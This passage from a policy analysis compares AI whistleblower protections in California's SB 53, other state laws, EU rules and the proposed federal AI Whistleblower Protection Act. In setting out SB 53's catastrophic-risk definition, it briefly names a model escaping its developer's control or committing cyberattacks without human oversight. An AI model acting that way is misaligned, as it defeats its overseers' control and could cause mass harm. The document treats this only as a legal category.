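*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have extra duties. The law's protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for critical safety risks, so it excludes an engineer on another team who sees an alarming test result. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the final version does not.

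A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
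- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The testers in the bioweapons example would probably qualify. Bullock and Arnold's evaluators probably wouldn't, because the damage is too small and a human criminal would be directing the attacks. The Institute for Law & AI gives a similar example of a model that helps terrorists make conventional explosives.

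Employees can also report breaches of the law's transparency rules, which may be more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if the framework requires an evaluation and a manager skips it, the company has broken the law. An employee who reports this doesn't have to show that 50 people might die. Colleagues outside the safety team can report it too, under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly confirms still applies to them.

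Each company writes its own framework, so a lab that expects complaints about a skipped evaluation can remove the requirement to run it in advance. The lab would then have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which would at least let outsiders see the change.

The law protects reports made to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak's messages to Ryan Greenblatt would probably not have qualified for protection, whatever they contained.

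As in Wallen Lawson's case, the employee need only show that retaliation contributed to the company's decision. If she wins, a court can make the company pay her legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Early relief matters because these cases can take years. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and he was still arguing over the correct legal test in 2022. Most employers say they are disciplining the employee for conduct unrelated to her claim, which the law still allows.

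SB 53 also allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of its transparency rules, but not for retaliation. The law requires companies to remind covered employees of their rights, either by posting a workplace notice or by writing to them every year. Luskin (2025) praises this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, though she criticises the law overall.

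From January 2027, the Attorney General must each year give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of covered employees' reports. The law doesn't require a figure for each company, and the Attorney General may well withhold one, since there are so few developers that it could expose the people who reported. Outsiders could still compare the total number of reports with the annual summary of critical safety incidents that California's Office of Emergency Services will produce. If that summary described ten incidents in a year when no employee had contacted the Attorney General, outsiders would have reason to ask whether staff had missed the warning signs or been afraid to report them.

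SB 53's protections against retaliation did not appear to have led to any public ruling or enforcement action by December 2026. The law had been in effect for less than a year, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests, so employees may have used it without outsiders knowing.

### New York and Illinois

New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) also have frontier AI laws, but staff there can rely on general whistleblower laws that are broader and don't require a billion dollars of damage. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that protects more than reports of illegal acts, apparently overlooking Illinois. However, most researchers at the leading labs work in California.

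*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that bills then under discussion in both states would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits. Such an audit examines how a company manages severe risks. It might reveal that nobody ever objects to a release, but only if the auditor asks about objections.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. No contract can waive these protections, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes.

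Under EU law, the worker's burden of proof is much lighter than in California. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had properly justified reasons. If someone employed under EU law were dismissed today in circumstances like those Devin Kim alleges at xAI, she would have to prove that she had reported a breach of the AI Act and lost her job, and the company would then have to justify the dismissal.

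The report must still concern a breach of EU law. This is less of an obstacle than it would be in most American states, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignores a grave danger may be breaking the law. The bigger limitation is that most staff at American labs don't have contracts under EU law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to measuring fear of speaking up. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture, and its suggested indicators include:

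- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
- internal channels that staff actually use and that lead to action;
- yearly reminders of the whistleblowing policy, which the company could publish on its website;
- no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The first indicator resembles what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends for nuclear plants. But the indicators are only examples, and the code doesn't require companies to publish survey results. A lab that disliked its staff's answers could point to a different indicator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

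### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would protect AI workers throughout the United States. Chuck Grassley led the three Republicans and three Democrats who introduced it. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

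Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection under the same danger standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But the wording about failing to respond could cause trouble for a tester who warns her manager on the day she finds a danger, because the company hasn't yet had time to respond. If her manager fires her that afternoon, she would have to argue that the firing was the failure to respond, or that she reasonably believed the company was already ignoring the danger.

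The table compares this bill with California's two statutes, assuming that the employee reports to a manager or the government.

| What she reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S.1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal release of a model that could help kill thousands with a bioweapon | Not protected | Protected if she works on safety risks | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
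| Legal release of a model that could help criminals cause $50 million in damage | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| A large developer skipping a test its framework requires | Protected | Protected if she works on safety risks | Protected only if this broke federal law or left a substantial danger unaddressed |
| Weak security that could let a spy steal model weights | Protected only if it breaks a law | Protected only if it breaches the transparency rules or creates a catastrophic risk | Protected |

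A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows her to sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the relevant facts. But she may have less time to file the first complaint. The bill borrows its procedure for that step from a whistleblower law that gives airline workers only 90 days, so someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might be too late.

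A worker who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for nine months, she would lose $300,000 in pay and receive $600,000 plus interest. The bill doesn't mention equity. A court could include lost shares in her compensation, but if it didn't, a researcher with $2 million in unvested equity would still be much worse off. The payout would hardly trouble a company that pays some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, though a trial that exposed its internal messages might.

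No contract could waive the protections in S.1792 or force a worker into arbitration before she sought them. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, says restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter AI workers from disclosing information to the federal government. Bullock and Arnold think the ban on waivers clearly resolves this problem. It does for reports to managers, agencies and Congress, but the bill doesn't protect statements to journalists or watchdog groups. It would not have given Daniel Kokotajlo the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, for which he believed he was giving up his equity.

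The bill had not become law by December 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. He and Coons had also proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain in mid-November.

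Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's bipartisan support should help, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any AI law uncertain.

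### Would Congress override California's protections?

Congress could also remove some existing protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, the draft would override state rules on AI development for three years while creating federal protections for whistleblowers. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two aims.

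Section 1102.5 would probably survive federal preemption of state AI laws because it applies to every employer in California and doesn't regulate how companies build models. SB 53 is more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expects the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized". A lawyer could argue that SB 53's ban on retaliation should stay because it regulates employment, not AI development. But if Congress preempted only the transparency rules, employees would lose protection for reporting a skipped evaluation unless a new federal duty replaced those rules.

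Obernolte and Trahan have since split their draft into separate bills, so Congress could pass the override without the whistleblower protections. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a possible floor vote in December, but no such vote appears to have taken place.

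Two other federal proposals would leave more state law in place. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and S.1792 contains no override. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics in both parties questioned the order's legal basis. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but a successful lawsuit could stop California from enforcing it.

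### Rules that would make retaliation easier to see

A ban on retaliation helps workers who are willing to sue, but outsiders learn little from it about a lab where everyone is afraid to speak. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in testing. It doesn't require them to publish their whistleblowing policies, the contracts they ask staff to sign, or figures on what happens to people who raise concerns. The table lists several possible additions to these requirements.

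| Rule | What outsiders would learn | How a company could evade it | A way to prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | What the company promises | Write a good policy and ignore it | Require outcome statistics too |
| Publish standard contracts and exit papers | Whether staff can criticise the company | Put restrictions into individual deals | Include every type of term offered that year |
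| Publish outcome statistics | Whether people who report tend to leave | Classify concerns as "feedback", or wait until the counting period ends before dismissing someone | Define a report broadly and follow people for two years |
| Regular outside audits | Whether the records are accurate | Hire a lenient auditor | Let a regulator choose or approve the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators with a right to interview staff | How many people expect retaliation | Choose the interviewees or brief them first | Random selection, with no managers or company lawyers present |

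The simplest of these would be to require companies to publish their contracts with employees. If the law had required this in 2019, outsiders could have read OpenAI's threat to employees' vested equity five years earlier than they did.

Outcome statistics would be more revealing but harder to interpret. The most useful figure is probably how many people leave after reporting a concern, compared with similar colleagues who didn't report one. Suppose 15% of a lab's safety staff leave in an ordinary year, but 12 of the 40 who raised concerns leave. If raising a concern made no difference, the chance of at least that many leaving would be only about 1%. If three of the ten people who raised concerns at a smaller lab left, the rate would be the same, but the chance of at least that many leaving would be about 18%. Small labs would need to combine several years of figures before anyone could draw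 a conclusion.

Even a large difference wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who raise concerns may already be unhappy and planning to leave. The company could help by publishing how many left voluntarily, though someone may resign because a manager has made their job unbearable.

The audits in current proposals focus on models and safety plans. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. An auditor could give a lab a good report for completing all its evaluations even if half of the evaluators were afraid of their manager. A right to interview staff in private would address this. Evaluators embedded in a company could also notice when someone stopped coming to meetings. But they could become friendly with managers or worry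 about losing their access, so an outside body should pay them and receive their findings directly.

### A government office that pays for reports

Beri and Baker recommend a central office that would receive reports about AI companies, investigate them and reward people whose information leads to a penalty. Financial rewards appeared to motivate at least some of the people in 27% of the cases they studied, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. Evidence is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives, which were present in at least 87% of their cases.

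Their model is the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. By mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people, or about $5 million each on average. An average award of that size is more than enough to replace $2 million in unvested equity. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, unless penalties are already large, because researchers may be giving up very lucrative careers. They add that the reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation and share the profit.

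California's current penalties are too small for a reward of this kind to work well. Thirty percent of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $300,000 per violation. Under the federal draft, a company that failed to comply for 100 days could owe $100 million, and even 10% of that would be $10 million. S.1792 offers no rewards.

An office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say only 30–50 employees sift the tips, which would be about 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would presumably receive far fewer, but checking a claim about an unreleased model takes expertise that few officials have.

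Beri and Baker also want the office to accept anonymous tips, protect its files from hackers and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. If the office published the number of reports it received about each lab, a lab could lower its count by pressing staff to complain internally first. The office should therefore ask people who contact it whether anyone discouraged them from doing so.

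### Secrets, weak claims and cost

The strongest objection to wider protection is that it could expose trade secrets. S.1792 reduces this risk by protecting only reports to managers, law enforcement, regulators and Congress, so a researcher who gave secrets to a competitor would not be covered. But the bill may go too far in protecting secrets. It covers only "lawful" disclosures, and the existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials applies only to suspected violations of the law. If a tester sent the government secret results about a dangerous but legal model, the company could argue that she had acted unlawfully and so lost her protection. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

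Reports can also create a security risk, since one might explain how to make a model produce a weapon. S.1792 would protect someone who sent such a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, many of whose offices are poorly equipped to guard it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a dedicated government channel experienced in handling sensitive material. Making that channel the only protected route would keep secrets safer, but staff would have no other protected way to report if the office running it ignored them. A better rule would encourage staff to use the secure channel first and still protect reports made elsewhere.

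Employees who are about to lose their jobs may also make weak complaints to protect themselves. To be protected, they would still need a reasonable belief in what they reported, and an employer with records of poor performance from before the complaint would have a good defence. Rewards give people another reason to make things up. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely succeed. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is $100 million, and a company has a 30% chance of paying it if it breaks the rule and a 1% chance if it obeys. Obeying saves it $29 million on average. If false tips gave an innocent company a 20% chance of being fined, obeying would save it only $10 million. An office that investigates badly could therefore give companies less reason to obey the rules.

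Cost is a poor objection to a ban on retaliation. Bullock and Arnold point out that S.1792 would only require companies to refrain from punishing people, and that several commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have welcomed similar measures. Audits and interviews cost money and take researchers' time, but when nuclear inspectors returned to Watts Bar in September 2016, the work took only six people four days. A developer with over $500 million in revenue could afford a similar inspection every year.

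### The White House accord

Companies can also promise openness without a law. In June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release, and Anthropic's chief executive responded by proposing mandatory third-party testing. On 29 September, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which they promised to work with outside evaluators.

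A voluntary agreement can take effect much sooner than a bill, and a willing company can go beyond what any legislature would require, as Anthropic did when it promised METR staff nearly the same access as employees. But neither evaluators nor employees can sue a company for breaking such a promise, and the company can decide how much access is enough. OpenAI's November agreement with METR, for example, gave less access than the three dismissed researchers thought the company had promised.
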